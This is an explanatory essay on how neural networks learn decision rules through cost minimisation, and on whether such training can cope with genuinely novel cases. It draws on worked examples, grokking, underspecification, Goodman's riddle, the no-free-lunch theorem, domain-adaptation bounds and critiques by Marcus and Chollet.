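# Learned decision rules in neural networks and whether optimisation can handle genuinely novel cases

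## How a neural network learns a decision rule by lowering a cost

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes in a list of numbers describing a case, multiplies and adds in several stages, and outputs other numbers. People or machines treat these outputs as decisions, such as marking an email as spam, rating a loan a bad risk, or turning a steering wheel two degrees left. Engineers collect examples whose right answers they know, measure how far the network's outputs are from those answers, and have a computer change the adjustable numbers until the measured error is low, without anyone writing down how to get from input to output. The trained network's decision rule is the mapping it computes from inputs to outputs or actions.

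A neural network is trained on a finite set of examples, and many rules give the same low error on those examples but different answers elsewhere. When a new case resembles none of the examples, the output depends on which of those rules the training happened to produce. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and about whether searching for the best score on known cases can produce good decisions in cases nobody anticipated.

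### Parameters, features and cost

A bank's programmer might write a rule such as "refuse the loan if repayments exceed 40% of income". Anyone can read that rule, object to it, or change the 40 to 35. In a neural network, the corresponding rule exists only as the values of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a single weight, such as 0.0173, rarely means anything by itself.

In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the Perceptron, which Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, treat as the ancestor of present methods. It read an image of 20 by 20 pixels through 400 photosensors, multiplied each reading by a coefficient and added up the results. If the sum was positive, the image went into one class, otherwise into the other. Whenever the machine put an image in the wrong class, it corrected its coefficients slightly. The 400 readings are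 called features, the numbers that describe a case, and the coefficients are called parameters. A modern network stacks many such weighted sums in layers, with a simple nonlinear step between them (a common one replaces every negative number with zero), so it can compute far more than a single weighted sum.

Training lowers a number called the cost, or loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. A common version squares the gap between each output and the right answer. The usual method for lowering the cost is gradient descent. For each weight, calculus gives a slope, which is how fast the cost would rise if that weight went up a little. The computer moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the cost, works out the slopes again, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The engineer sets the step size, which controls how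 far each move goes. The engineer's intentions in collecting the examples affect the weights only through the cost.

### Held-out testing and the training distribution

A low cost on the training examples is weak evidence that a network will do well on new ones, because a network with enough parameters can store the answers. Hardt and Recht give the extreme case of a model that computes a weighted sum and has more weights than there are training and test examples together. Some setting of those weights gets every training example exactly right and returns random answers on every test example.

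Engineers therefore keep some examples, the test set, out of training and measure the network's accuracy on those, which is called held-out accuracy. Google's *peril of overfitting*, a page of its introductory course, says that a good result is a useful indicator of performance on new data if the test set is large enough and nobody keeps reusing it. The new data must also come from the same source as the old. The training distribution is the population of cases from which the training examples come, together with how often each sort of case occurs in it. A case from that population is in-distribution, and a case from a different one is out-of-distribution. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, assumes that training and test data share a distribution, and says that without some such assumption "we would be dead in the water".

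In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley drew up a life table from records of births and deaths in Breslau, and used it to calculate what a life annuity should cost a buyer of a given age. Hardt and Recht describe this as an early case of prediction from past patterns alone, with no theory of why people die. The prices are sound for buyers who die at Breslau's rates but not for soldiers on campaign, and checking the table against more Breslau records would never reveal the error.

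### A worked example with two features

Suppose the intended rule is that the output equals the first feature, y = x₁. In the training data, a second feature always happens to be three times the first, x₂ = 3·x₁. The model predicts w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. Both weights start at zero, the step size is 0.05, and the cost is half the squared error. One training example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, so its correct output is 1.

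Write e for the prediction minus the right answer. The slope of the cost is e·x₁ for the first weight and e·x₂ for the second. At the start the prediction is 0, so e is −1 and the slopes are −1 and −3. Multiplying by the step size and moving against the slope raises w₁ by 0.05 and w₂ by 0.15. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
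| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.0875 | 0.2625 | 0.875 | 0.008 |
| limit | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

Each step halves the error, and the weights settle at (0.1, 0.3), where the cost is zero, its minimum. The model also predicts held-out examples exactly. For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 6, it returns 0.2 + 1.8 = 2. But in its prediction of 1 on the training example, x₁, the feature that was supposed to matter, contributes 0.1, while x₂ contributes 0.9. The second weight grew three times as fast as the first only because x₂ is three times as large as x₁.

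The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −3 breaks the link between the features. On this input, the model returns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 instead of the intended 1.

The optimisation worked correctly. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 has zero cost on this data, and on the new input such a pair returns 2w₁ − 1, which can be any number. Training reached (0.1, 0.3) because of where it started. Every step points in the direction (1, 3), so a start at zero leads to the zero-cost point nearest to zero. Hardt and Recht derive the general formula for this point, w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, where X holds the training inputs and y the right answers. Here XXᵀ is 1 + 9 = 10, and the result is (1, 3) divided by 10. The paper *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) builds on the same dependence on the starting point. A start at (0.9, −0.3) leads instead to (1, 0), the intended rule. The first three predictions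 are again 0, 0.5 and 0.75, and the cost falls through exactly the same values, so an engineer watching the cost could not tell the two runs apart.

A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another that fits equally well. Here the bias comes from the starting point, but engineers often add one on purpose by including a small penalty for large weights in the cost. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that, for models of this kind, a small penalty brings the weights close to the smallest zero-cost solution from any starting point. In the example, that solution is (0.1, 0.3), so the second run would no longer reach the good result it got by luck. Adding a training example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = −3 and the answer 1 is a much better remedy, because (1, 0) is then the only pair of weights with zero cost. However, this requires someone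 to have thought of that case beforehand.

A shortcut is a rule that fits the training data through a pattern outside the intended rule. Something similar happens in real networks, although they are nonlinear and their features overlap less neatly. The experiments in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separately varied how well a feature predicts the answer and how available it is (roughly, how easily a model can pick it up from the input). Compared with the statistically optimal use of the data, deep networks relied too much on the more available feature, sometimes at the expense of a more predictive one. A follow-up, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), found that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the right answer increases.

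### A rule read out of a real network

The rule is easy to see in a network with two weights, but normally not in one with hundreds of thousands. Researchers have managed to find it in some small networks, most famously those trained on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) uses the example of a twelve-hour dial, where 8 + 6 gives 2.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on part of a table of arithmetic results and tested them on the missing entries. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. For division modulo 97, where counting returns to 0 after 96, the networks trained on half the table. Accuracy on that half was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved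 until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near the millionth. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. It did not occur for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where the networks never got past memorising, even with 95% of the table to train on.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the weights of such a network and recovered the rule it had learned. The network added numbers modulo 113, wrapping back to 0 after 112. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

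1. The first layer turns each number a into an angle, 2πk·a/113, and represents it by its sine and cosine. It does this for a handful of whole numbers k, of which the later layers use five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The middle layers add the two angles, using the school identity cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B and its partner for the sine.
3. For each candidate answer c, the last layer computes the cosine of 2πk(a + b − c)/113 and sums over the five values of k. At the right answer every cosine equals 1.

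The network uses several values of k because with only one, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 is almost a whole number of turns from the right one, so it scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. With k = 35, the same wrong answer is nearly half a turn away and scores −0.99. If all five values of k counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

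The evidence that the network computes this comes mostly from deleting parts of its output. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance dropped to chance. When they removed everything else, the cost fell by 70%. They also tracked the rule as it formed. The network memorised for roughly the first 1,400 passes. The circular rule then grew until about pass 9,400, while the test score stayed flat. The test score jumped only after that, as the memorised answers faded from the weights. They attribute the fading to weight decay, which constantly pulls every weight towards zero, because the circular rule needs smaller weights than memorised answers do. This fits their networks, which never generalised without weight decay or some substitute for it. But weight decay cannot be the full explanation, because Power and colleagues used none in the million-step run. Random noise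 in the training steps could plausibly have had the same effect there, as they found that adding some helped.

A preference for small weights led to the wrong rule in the two-feature example and to the right one on the dial of 113. The preference helps only when the intended rule happens to be the one with small weights.

Later work has complicated the picture that networks memorise first and generalise afterwards. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained a simpler type of network on a dial of 97 with up to 30% of the training answers deliberately wrong. At the worst setting the network got 0.40% of unseen sums right. Swaroop then replaced each neuron's ragged weights with the closest clean wave, keeping only its frequency and offsets, and accuracy rose to 95.8%. Most of the rule was therefore already present in a network that got almost every unseen sum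 wrong. A control with random weights persuaded Swaroop that the clean waves did not supply the answer by themselves. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, also find a rough version of the wave solution during memorisation. In their account, the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron ends up with, and the neurons' individually unreliable outputs add up to the right answer much as votes do. They also found that the network learned pairs that appear in both orders, such as 3 + 7 and 7 + 3, before the rarer pairs that appear only once, on which its accuracy fell to zero early in training.

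Networks with perfect scores can contain different rules. *The Clock and the Pizza* describes a second algorithm for the same sums, and which of the two a network learns changes sharply with its width or the strength of one of its components. The difference may partly depend on the level of description, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one abstract procedure.

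So training can produce a real rule that goes well beyond a table of stored answers. It is less clear how far this finding extends. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work for one small network and one task, and nearly four years later the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still names grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely shown a mechanism forming before it is visible in behaviour. The test was also easy. The experimenters picked the training pairs at random from the whole table, so each number appeared in training with dozens of different partners, and the unseen sums were in-distribution. The network has only 113 input symbols, so it cannot be tested on a new number.

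### Four degrees of newness

Cases can be new in quite different ways. Suppose a supermarket trains a neural network to identify fruit and vegetables from a camera at the till, using photographs taken in one shop over one summer.

If a shop till has been trained to recognise fruit, another apple from the same crate as the training apples is in-distribution, meaning it is a new example of the same kind. Held-out accuracy, which is measured on examples not used in training, is a fair estimate of how often the till will identify such apples correctly.

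By January the light is weaker and oranges have risen from a twentieth of purchases to a third, but every item is still of a kind that appears in the summer photographs.

Then the shop begins to sell lemons in nets. The photographs include loose lemons and netted onions but no netted lemons, so this is a new combination of familiar parts. The input that the two-feature model failed on can also be a new combination. If the training data included x₁ = −1 with x₂ = −3, then x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −3 were each familiar, and only the pairing was new.

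Finally, suppose a customer puts down a half-eaten apple that she brought from home. The camera identifies it correctly and the till charges her for it. The network had no output for "not ours to sell", a photograph doesn't show who owns an apple, and the cost in training counted misidentified fruit but not unfair charges. Better recognition of apples would not help in such a case, because the inputs, the options or the cost were not designed for the decision.

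All of these except the apple from the crate are out-of-distribution. A "genuinely novel case" is, more narrowly, one of a kind that the training data did not cover, or one that the listed options or the cost were not designed for. The netted lemon is a mild example, and the half-eaten apple is a strong one. The boundaries are not sharp, since a dark enough shop in effect produces a new kind of photograph. The distinctions still matter for reading the evidence, because success with January's oranges is no reason to expect success with the customer's own apple.

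### The question and five answers to it

There are five competing views on whether searching for an optimum, meaning the lowest cost or the highest score, can produce good decisions in genuinely novel cases. They differ partly on facts about networks and partly on what a good decision is.

- The lowest cost leaves the rule undetermined: training can return many rules with equal held-out accuracy that behave differently elsewhere, a condition known as underspecification, so a good score is no assurance about a new case.
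- Learned rules do not extend beyond the training data, and apparent successes on new cases come from cases that were closer to that data than they looked.
- Broad data and a preference for simple rules are enough, because when the examples are varied and training tends towards rules with a short description (simplicity bias), the rule it finds will usually be the one that also holds elsewhere.
- New cases can be solved by searching when they arise, so that less hangs on the stored rule; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits significant recent gains to techniques that let a system spend more computation on intermediate steps before it gives a final answer.
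- Judging a new case is not a search for an optimum in the first place, since someone must work out what is at stake and what the options are before there is anything to optimise.

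## The view that the lowest cost leaves the rule undetermined

The two training runs in the two-feature example had the same cost at every step, but only one ended with the intended rule. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) argue that ordinary machine learning often has this problem, and that it is a key reason why models that test well behave badly in use.

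### Rules that tie on the held-out test

Let F be the set of all rules that a given network could compute under some setting of its weights, and let C(f) be the average cost of a rule f over the training distribution. The near-optimal set, F*, contains every rule that does about as well as the best one:

F* = { f in F : C(f) ≤ C_min + ε }

Here C_min is the lowest average cost of any rule in F, and ε is a margin too small to matter. In the two-feature example with ε = 0, F* is the whole line of weights where w₁ + 3w₂ = 1.

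An engineer can infer from a good held-out score that the trained rule is in F*. But every member of F* gets practically the same score, so the score cannot determine which member training produces. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, list some of the factors that do: the random starting weights, the order in which the computer reads the examples, and even the hardware. Suppose the engineer also needs the rule to work with a new type of camera. F* may well contain a rule that does, but this need does not affect which rule the procedure produces.

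Training has an inductive bias that influences which rule the network learns, so the choice is arbitrary only with respect to what people need. The bias may still happen to favour the rules they want, but an engineer who checks only held-out accuracy will never find out whether it did. Collecting more examples from the same source helps a little, because it exposes rules that go wrong on cases that are rare there, but it cannot separate two rules that differ only on cases the source never produces.

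### Failures that better optimisation would not prevent

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which a misleading feature lowers the cost. Skin-cancer classifiers can fail in both ways. Doctors often mark the skin around a suspicious mole in ink, so ink tends to appear with cancer in hospital photographs.

Suppose the photograph of the mole leaves some doubt about the diagnosis, and the ink reflects what the doctor concluded from examining the patient. A rule that uses the ink is then more accurate on the training distribution than any rule that ignores it. A perfect optimiser would choose a rule that uses the ink from any starting point, and the classifier would fail at a clinic where doctors don't mark the skin. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. The engineer can prevent it only by changing the data or the cost function,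 and has to accept a lower held-out score.

Suppose instead that the mole alone is enough for the right diagnosis and the ink adds no further information. A rule that uses the mole and a rule that uses the ink get the same score, so both are in F*, and different training runs may end with different ones. The engineer could then have the good rule without giving up any held-out accuracy.

Retraining the network with a new random seed, the number that fixes its starting weights and the order of its examples, helps to distinguish structural failure from underspecification. A structural failure recurs with every seed. With underspecification, behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can change from seed to seed while the held-out score stays the same. Such variation indicates underspecification, but agreement between seeds doesn't rule it out. If every seed shares a bias towards the ink, all the runs will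 agree and be wrong, as happens in the two-feature example whenever training starts at zero.

### An epidemic with two possible peaks

D'Amour and colleagues also give an example from epidemiology that needs only two parameters. The SIR model, which Faris (2021), in *The SIR model of an epidemic*, explains with little more than school calculus, divides a population into a susceptible share S, an infected share I and a removed share, meaning people who have recovered or died. Write β for the rate at which an infected person passes the disease on when everyone around is susceptible, and D for the average number of days a person stays infectious. The shares then change like this:

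dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − I/D

At the start of an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D a day. Early case counts reveal little besides this difference. The rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 (0.3 − 0.1) and when β = 0.7 and D = 2 (0.7 − 0.5). If ten people in a population of a million are infected on day 0, both versions of the model predict between 540 and 550 infected people on day 20.

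After that they diverge. The number of infected people stops growing when βS falls to 1/D, which happens at S = 1/R. Here R = βD is the number of people one infected person infects at the start of the epidemic. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dI/dS = −1 + 1/(RS), and integrating from the start of the epidemic gives I = 1 − S + (ln S)/R. Substituting S = 1/R gives the share of the population infected at the peak, 1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

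| | β = 0.3, D = 10 | β = 0.7, D = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R | 3 | 1.4 |
| Infected at the peak | 30% | 4.5% |
| Infected by the end | 94% | 51% |

In a country of a million people, that is the difference between 300,000 people ill at once and 45,000. A computer that fits β and D to the first three weeks of cases will find an excellent fit, but which one it finds depends on where it starts, because every pair of values with β − 1/D = 0.2 fits about equally well.

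Real forecasters have this problem too. In the simulations of *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023), the plausible parameter values quickly narrow to combinations that give about the same growth rate, but the data provide information about the peak only as infections begin to level off. *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1 wave in England* (2024) adds two unknowns, the share of people who were initially susceptible and the share of infections that lead to a reported case or a hospital admission.

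In the example, a doctor who followed some patients and found them infectious for ten days would largely settle the question. That is a different kind of measurement from a case count, and the forecaster has to know to ask for it. More case counts from the same three weeks would not help, however accurate they were.

### Fifty classifiers and a thousand genetic scores

The epidemic example shows that a tie can matter a great deal. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times, with only tiny changes between runs, to test whether such ties are common in the networks people actually use.

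D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in random seed. They classified 75.9% of held-out photographs correctly, give or take 0.11 percentage points, so by the usual standard they were interchangeable. The researchers then ran stress tests, including versions of the same photographs with pixelation, motion blur and other damage. They report that accuracy on some of these tests varied between copies by orders of magnitude more than it did on the original held-out photographs.

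The team found a similar pattern with much more data. They repeated the experiment using a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, and varied the seed only in the final stage of training. This counts against the view that broad data determines which rule a network learns, although broad data may still affect the models' average performance.

In the medical example, networks learned to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the stress test used pictures from a type of camera that was absent from training. Again, the seed made more difference on the new camera than one would expect from the ordinary test. A hospital that bought one of these models could not have told from its held-out accuracy whether it would work well with that camera.

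A genetic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. In genetics, the tie arises because neighbouring variants usually pass from parent to child together, so several of them can stand in for the one that matters. Which ones can do so differs between populations. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores that used different stand-ins and measured how well each worked for British and for non-British people. The correlation between the two results was 0.135, so a score's performance among British people accounted for less than 2% of the variation in its performance among non-British people.

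They found the same pattern in models that predict kidney injury from hospital records. Depending on the random seed, the models relied more on the patient's physiology or more on traces of how the hospital operates.

These experiments predate current language models, but the effect has also appeared in newer systems. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) examined language models adapted to understand speech. Six training runs that differed in seed had word error rates within 0.04 points of each other on held-out recordings. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, their error rates spread over 8.57 points, and the run with the best held-out score did worst. One measure of how unequally the models performed across accents also varied widely between seeds, but differences in overall accuracy accounted for 96% of that variation.

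The spread between copies is stronger evidence for underspecification than a drop in average accuracy, because heavy blur destroys information and would hurt even the best possible rule. Papers on medical imaging often claim that one model beats another, but if two copies of the same model can differ by a significant amount, a difference between two models may mean very little. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show how much this raises the evidence needed for such a claim. Averaging over many seeds gives a steadier comparison, but a hospital normally installs a single copy, which may perform better or worse than the average.

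### Goodman's emeralds

Philosophers were already discussing ties of this sort in the 1950s, when Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to illustrate them. Chart (1997), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, gives what he says is the original definition, using a date that was then still in the future: something is grue if it is green and was first observed before 1 January 2000, or if it is blue and was not observed before then. The definition does not require any emerald to change colour.

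An object is "grue" if it is green and first seen before 2000, or blue and not seen before then. Every emerald seen by the end of 1999 was green, and therefore also grue, so the same evidence fitted both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two hypotheses implied different colours, green and blue, for the first emerald mined in 2000.

Most people would reply that "green" is simpler, since defining "grue" requires a date. As *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) points out, learning theory, the mathematics behind machine learning, also favours the simplest rule that fits. Goodman thought simplicity depends on the language one starts from. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains his argument using a second invented word, "bleen", for things that are blue before the date and green after it. People who grew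 up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "all emeralds are grue" short and natural, and would have to define "green" as grue up to the date and bleen afterwards.

The same paper dismisses such people because they have defined their concepts "against the grain of the world" and can expect to make bad predictions. That seems right but incomplete, because nobody can inspect the grain of the world directly. People infer it from past experience, which fits "grue" as well as "green".

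A neural network has something like its own language, made up of how it represents its inputs and what its layers can easily compute. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that humans notice the similarity between green things because noticing it was useful to our ancestors. Networks, which have no such ancestry, pick up features that predict the right answer well but that people can't make sense of. These features are responsible for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. It is hard to say whether such features are real patterns that people miss or a network's version of "grue".

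Goodman's riddle shows that no finite set of examples can single out one rule. It does not show that networks will choose badly, because it applies equally to people, who still generalise well enough. Philosophers have not agreed on an answer. Scorzato (2025) proposes one in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* and argues that a solution must cover scientific models in general, not just "grue".

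### The no-free-lunch theorem and the reply to it

Computer scientists later made a related point with arithmetic. Suppose there are five possible cases, each with the answer yes or no, and a learner has seen the answers to three of them. The other two answers could be yes and yes, yes and no, no and yes, or no and no. If these four combinations are equally likely, a learner that predicts yes for both gets two, one, one or none right, an average of one. Every other pair of predictions has the same average.

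The general result is the no-free-lunch theorem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) credits Wolpert and Schaffer with proving in the 1990s that every learner is right on 50% of unseen examples, on average over all yes-or-no problems. By this measure, a state-of-the-art network does no better than random guessing. Another version of the theorem, which does not involve averaging, states that for every learner there is some problem on which it does poorly while a different learner is perfect.

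Goldblum and colleagues accept the theorem but say it has little to do with practice, because nearly all the problems in that average are noise. They make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. Very few strings have a program much shorter than themselves, and at most one in about 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

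The answers in real datasets are far from random. If a network predicts them well, a compressed copy of the network and a list of corrections may take up less space than the answers themselves. Goldblum and colleagues did this for tables of data and collections of images, and in most cases saved a great deal of space, which would be practically impossible if the answers were random.

They also argue that networks themselves favour simple patterns. They rearranged tables about airline delays and web page clicks into images, and networks built for computer vision still learned to predict the answers from them. Untrained language models with random weights already favoured simple number sequences. The paper uses this preference to derive a guarantee on error that tightens as the description of the rule gets shorter.

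This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the theorem makes learning hopeless, but it leaves open which rule a network will learn when several simple ones fit. Ink around a mole, for example, is a simple pattern, possibly simpler than anything in the mole. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish a problem on which a learner generalises poorly from an out-of-distribution input on which a trained model fails.

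*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) raises a further difficulty about justifying the inductive bias that every learner needs. People usually justify a bias by pointing to earlier problems on which it worked, but expecting it to work on the next problem is another induction, which needs justifying in the same way. The paper argues from the no-free-lunch theorems that neither experience nor evolution can supply the bias from nothing.

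### The Ben-David bound on error in a new domain

The arguments so far give no figure for how much accuracy a rule could lose in a new setting. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove an upper limit for yes-or-no decisions. Let S be the source domain, where the training examples come from, and T the target domain, where people will use the rule. H is the class of rules that the learner can choose from. Leaving aside a correction for sample size, every rule in H satisfies

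error in T ≤ error in S + ½·d(S, T) + λ

- The error in S is what training reduces and what a held-out test estimates.
- The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently two rules can relate to each other in the two domains. Take two rules from H, work out how often they disagree in S and how often in T, and note the gap. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair of rules in H can produce.
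- The term λ is the lowest total error, S and T added together, that any single rule in H achieves.

In the skin-cancer example, a rule based on the mole and one based on the ink might agree on 99% of photographs from the training hospital. At a clinic where nobody draws on the skin, the ink rule classifies every mole as harmless, so the two rules disagree on every cancer, which might be 20% of the photographs. The disagreement rates at the two sites differ by 19 percentage points, so d is at least 0.38, and the bound cannot guarantee an error below 19% at the clinic even if the model was perfect at the hospital. λ is close to zero because the mole rule does well in both places. A good rule therefore exists, but a low error in S does not guarantee that training has found it, which is the problem of underspecification.

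When λ is large, no rule in H is good in both domains, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that one cannot hope to find a good rule for T by training on S alone.

Engineers can estimate the divergence without knowing the right answers in T. They mix cases from both domains and train a classifier to predict which domain each case came from. If the classifier does no better than chance, the domains are close. They would need right answers from T to find λ, so in practice they assume it is small.

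The correction for sample size makes the bound hard to use for large networks. It is 4√((2V·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m), where m is the number of unlabelled cases from each domain and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. V, a measure of the richness of H, is the largest number of cases on which its rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. With V = 1,000, m = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the correction is 1.98, which exceeds the maximum possible error rate of 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 60 million cases from each domain, and large networks have a V far higher than 1,000.

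A high value means only that this theorem doesn't guarantee the rule will work in T; the rule may still work. More importantly for novel cases, nobody can compute the bound without a sample from T. It is useful for a spam filter that is moving to a new user whose mail is already arriving, but not for the first case of a kind that nobody has met.

### Stating the requirement and testing for it

D'Amour and colleagues argue that if the procedure enforces only held-out accuracy, people should write down their other requirements and test for those too, rather than give up on training. One of their stress tests measures accuracy separately for each group of patients, as the team did for skin types in a model that recognises skin conditions. Another uses data from elsewhere, such as the pictures from the new retinal camera. A third changes a detail of the input that should not affect the output,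 such as the gender of a person in a sentence, to see whether it does.

If 50 classifiers tie on the ordinary test, engineers can choose the one that performs best on blurred images without losing any ordinary accuracy. But a stress test, like a held-out test, becomes less reliable if engineers keep reusing it.

D'Amour and Heller suggest that once a requirement can be measured, engineers can go beyond choosing among finished models and try to improve how well models meet it, for example by adding altered copies of the training examples, training on broader data first, or building in knowledge of what causes what. Other researchers have tried to train directly for rules that hold across several sources of data. Medicine is further along because its reporting guidelines already covered external validation, which means checking a model on patients from somewhere else. D'Amour and Heller expect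 that this work will need to be repeated because both the requirements and the world keep changing.

All of this depends on someone having thought of the requirement. The retina team tested a new camera because they knew that clinics use different cameras, but their test doesn't measure performance on a patient with an eye disease nobody has described yet. The supermarket could have written a stress test for dim winter light, and perhaps for lemons in nets. It could have written one for the half-eaten apple only if someone had imagined a customer bringing her own food.

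## The view that learned rules do not extend beyond the training data

Underspecification leaves some hope, because the rules that training could return often include one that works on new cases. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is more pessimistic. He thinks standard neural networks do well near their training examples and badly elsewhere. He also thinks more data will not solve the problem, because there will always be cases that nobody collected.

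### What Marcus, Chollet and LeCun think is missing

In *Breaking news*, Marcus traces his argument to a paper he published in 1998. He writes that neural networks can generalise "within a space of training examples" but have considerable trouble beyond it. He thinks they lack operations over variables, which are rules that treat every value the same way, as the instruction "return x" does.

In an example that goes back to Marcus's early work, a network has to copy binary numbers, and every training number ends in 0, such as 0110 or 1010. The slope for a weight is the error times the input, as in the two-feature example. Because the last input is always 0, the weights attached to it never change, while training pushes the last output towards 0 every time. Given 1111, the network will typically return 1110, whereas a program that simply returns its input would correctly return 1111. However,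 "copy three digits and then write 0" fits the training data just as well as "return x", so the example shows that the network's inductive bias differs from ours.

In *Math is hard* (2023), Marcus makes the same complaint about MathGLM, a language model with two billion parameters. After training on 50 million arithmetic records, it still got some long multiplications wrong. A calculator gets these right because it follows the same steps whatever the digits are.

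Other critics put more weight on causal models, which represent what causes what. In the skin-cancer example, a system that modelled the ink as a result of a doctor's suspicion would not treat a lack of ink as a sign of health.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, argued in 2019 that people measure a system's skill when they should measure its intelligence. He defined skill as how well a system does a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. If two students get the same exam mark, one after ten hours of study and the other after ten thousand, the mark doesn't show how much more study the second one needed. With enough training data, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task, so a high score alone is little evidence of how the system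 would handle a new one.

Mynavi News' *生成AIはなぜ単純な質問を間違えるのか* (2026) quotes from a book by Chollet and Matthew Watson, who hold that a language model's success depends on how familiar a problem is, not how complex it is. For some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, presumably because the trick question with one kilo of each is common on the internet. They also describe a problem that asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, but models that got this right for common values such as N = 3 and M = 2 often failed with other numbers. Chollet and Watson want to combine networks with something closer to ordinary programs. Their examples are weak evidence about current systems, since developers have had years to fix such errors.

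Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also holds that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He objects mainly that they learn to predict text, whereas he thinks a system needs an internal model of how the physical world behaves before it can plan well. He does not conclude that neural networks are the wrong tool, and he co-wrote the best-known argument against the claim that they can only interpolate.

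Marcus now says that the industry has quietly accepted his view. In an interview published on 7 November 2026 and reported in Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), he says that since late 2023 companies have surrounded their language models with conventional code. He calls the result neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with explicit rules. The column's main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose accidentally published source code ran to more than 500,000 lines, all of it outside the model.

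Companies write a lot of code around their models, which suggests that the models are not enough by themselves. But Infobae also points out that this code only manages permissions, tools and memory, while the knowledge of the subject comes from the model. Such code is rather different from the operations over variables that Marcus asked for in 1998. It also makes his claim harder to test, because when the combined system solves a new problem, his critics can credit the network and he can credit the code. Someone would have to run the network without the code to find out which explanation is right.

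### Straight lines outside the training range

The mathematics of a simple network gives Marcus some support. A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero. With one input x, a unit in the first layer computes max(0, w·x + b), whose graph is flat on one side of a kink and a sloping straight line on the other. The network adds up many such graphs, so its output is a chain of straight pieces with a finite number of kinks. Beyond the last kink, the output follows a single straight line.

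Suppose an engineer fits a network of this kind to y = x², using examples with x between −1 and 1. If the pieces join points on the curve spaced 0.1 apart in x, the error in that range is at most 0.0025. The last piece has a slope of 1.9, and shorter pieces would bring it closer to 2, the slope of the curve at x = 1. If we round the slope to 2, the network computes 2x − 1 for every x above 1.

| x | Right answer | Network | Error |
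|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 | 81 |

The error is (x − 1)², so it is small just outside the range and large further away. More examples between −1 and 1 would only bring the network's answer at 10 closer to 19.

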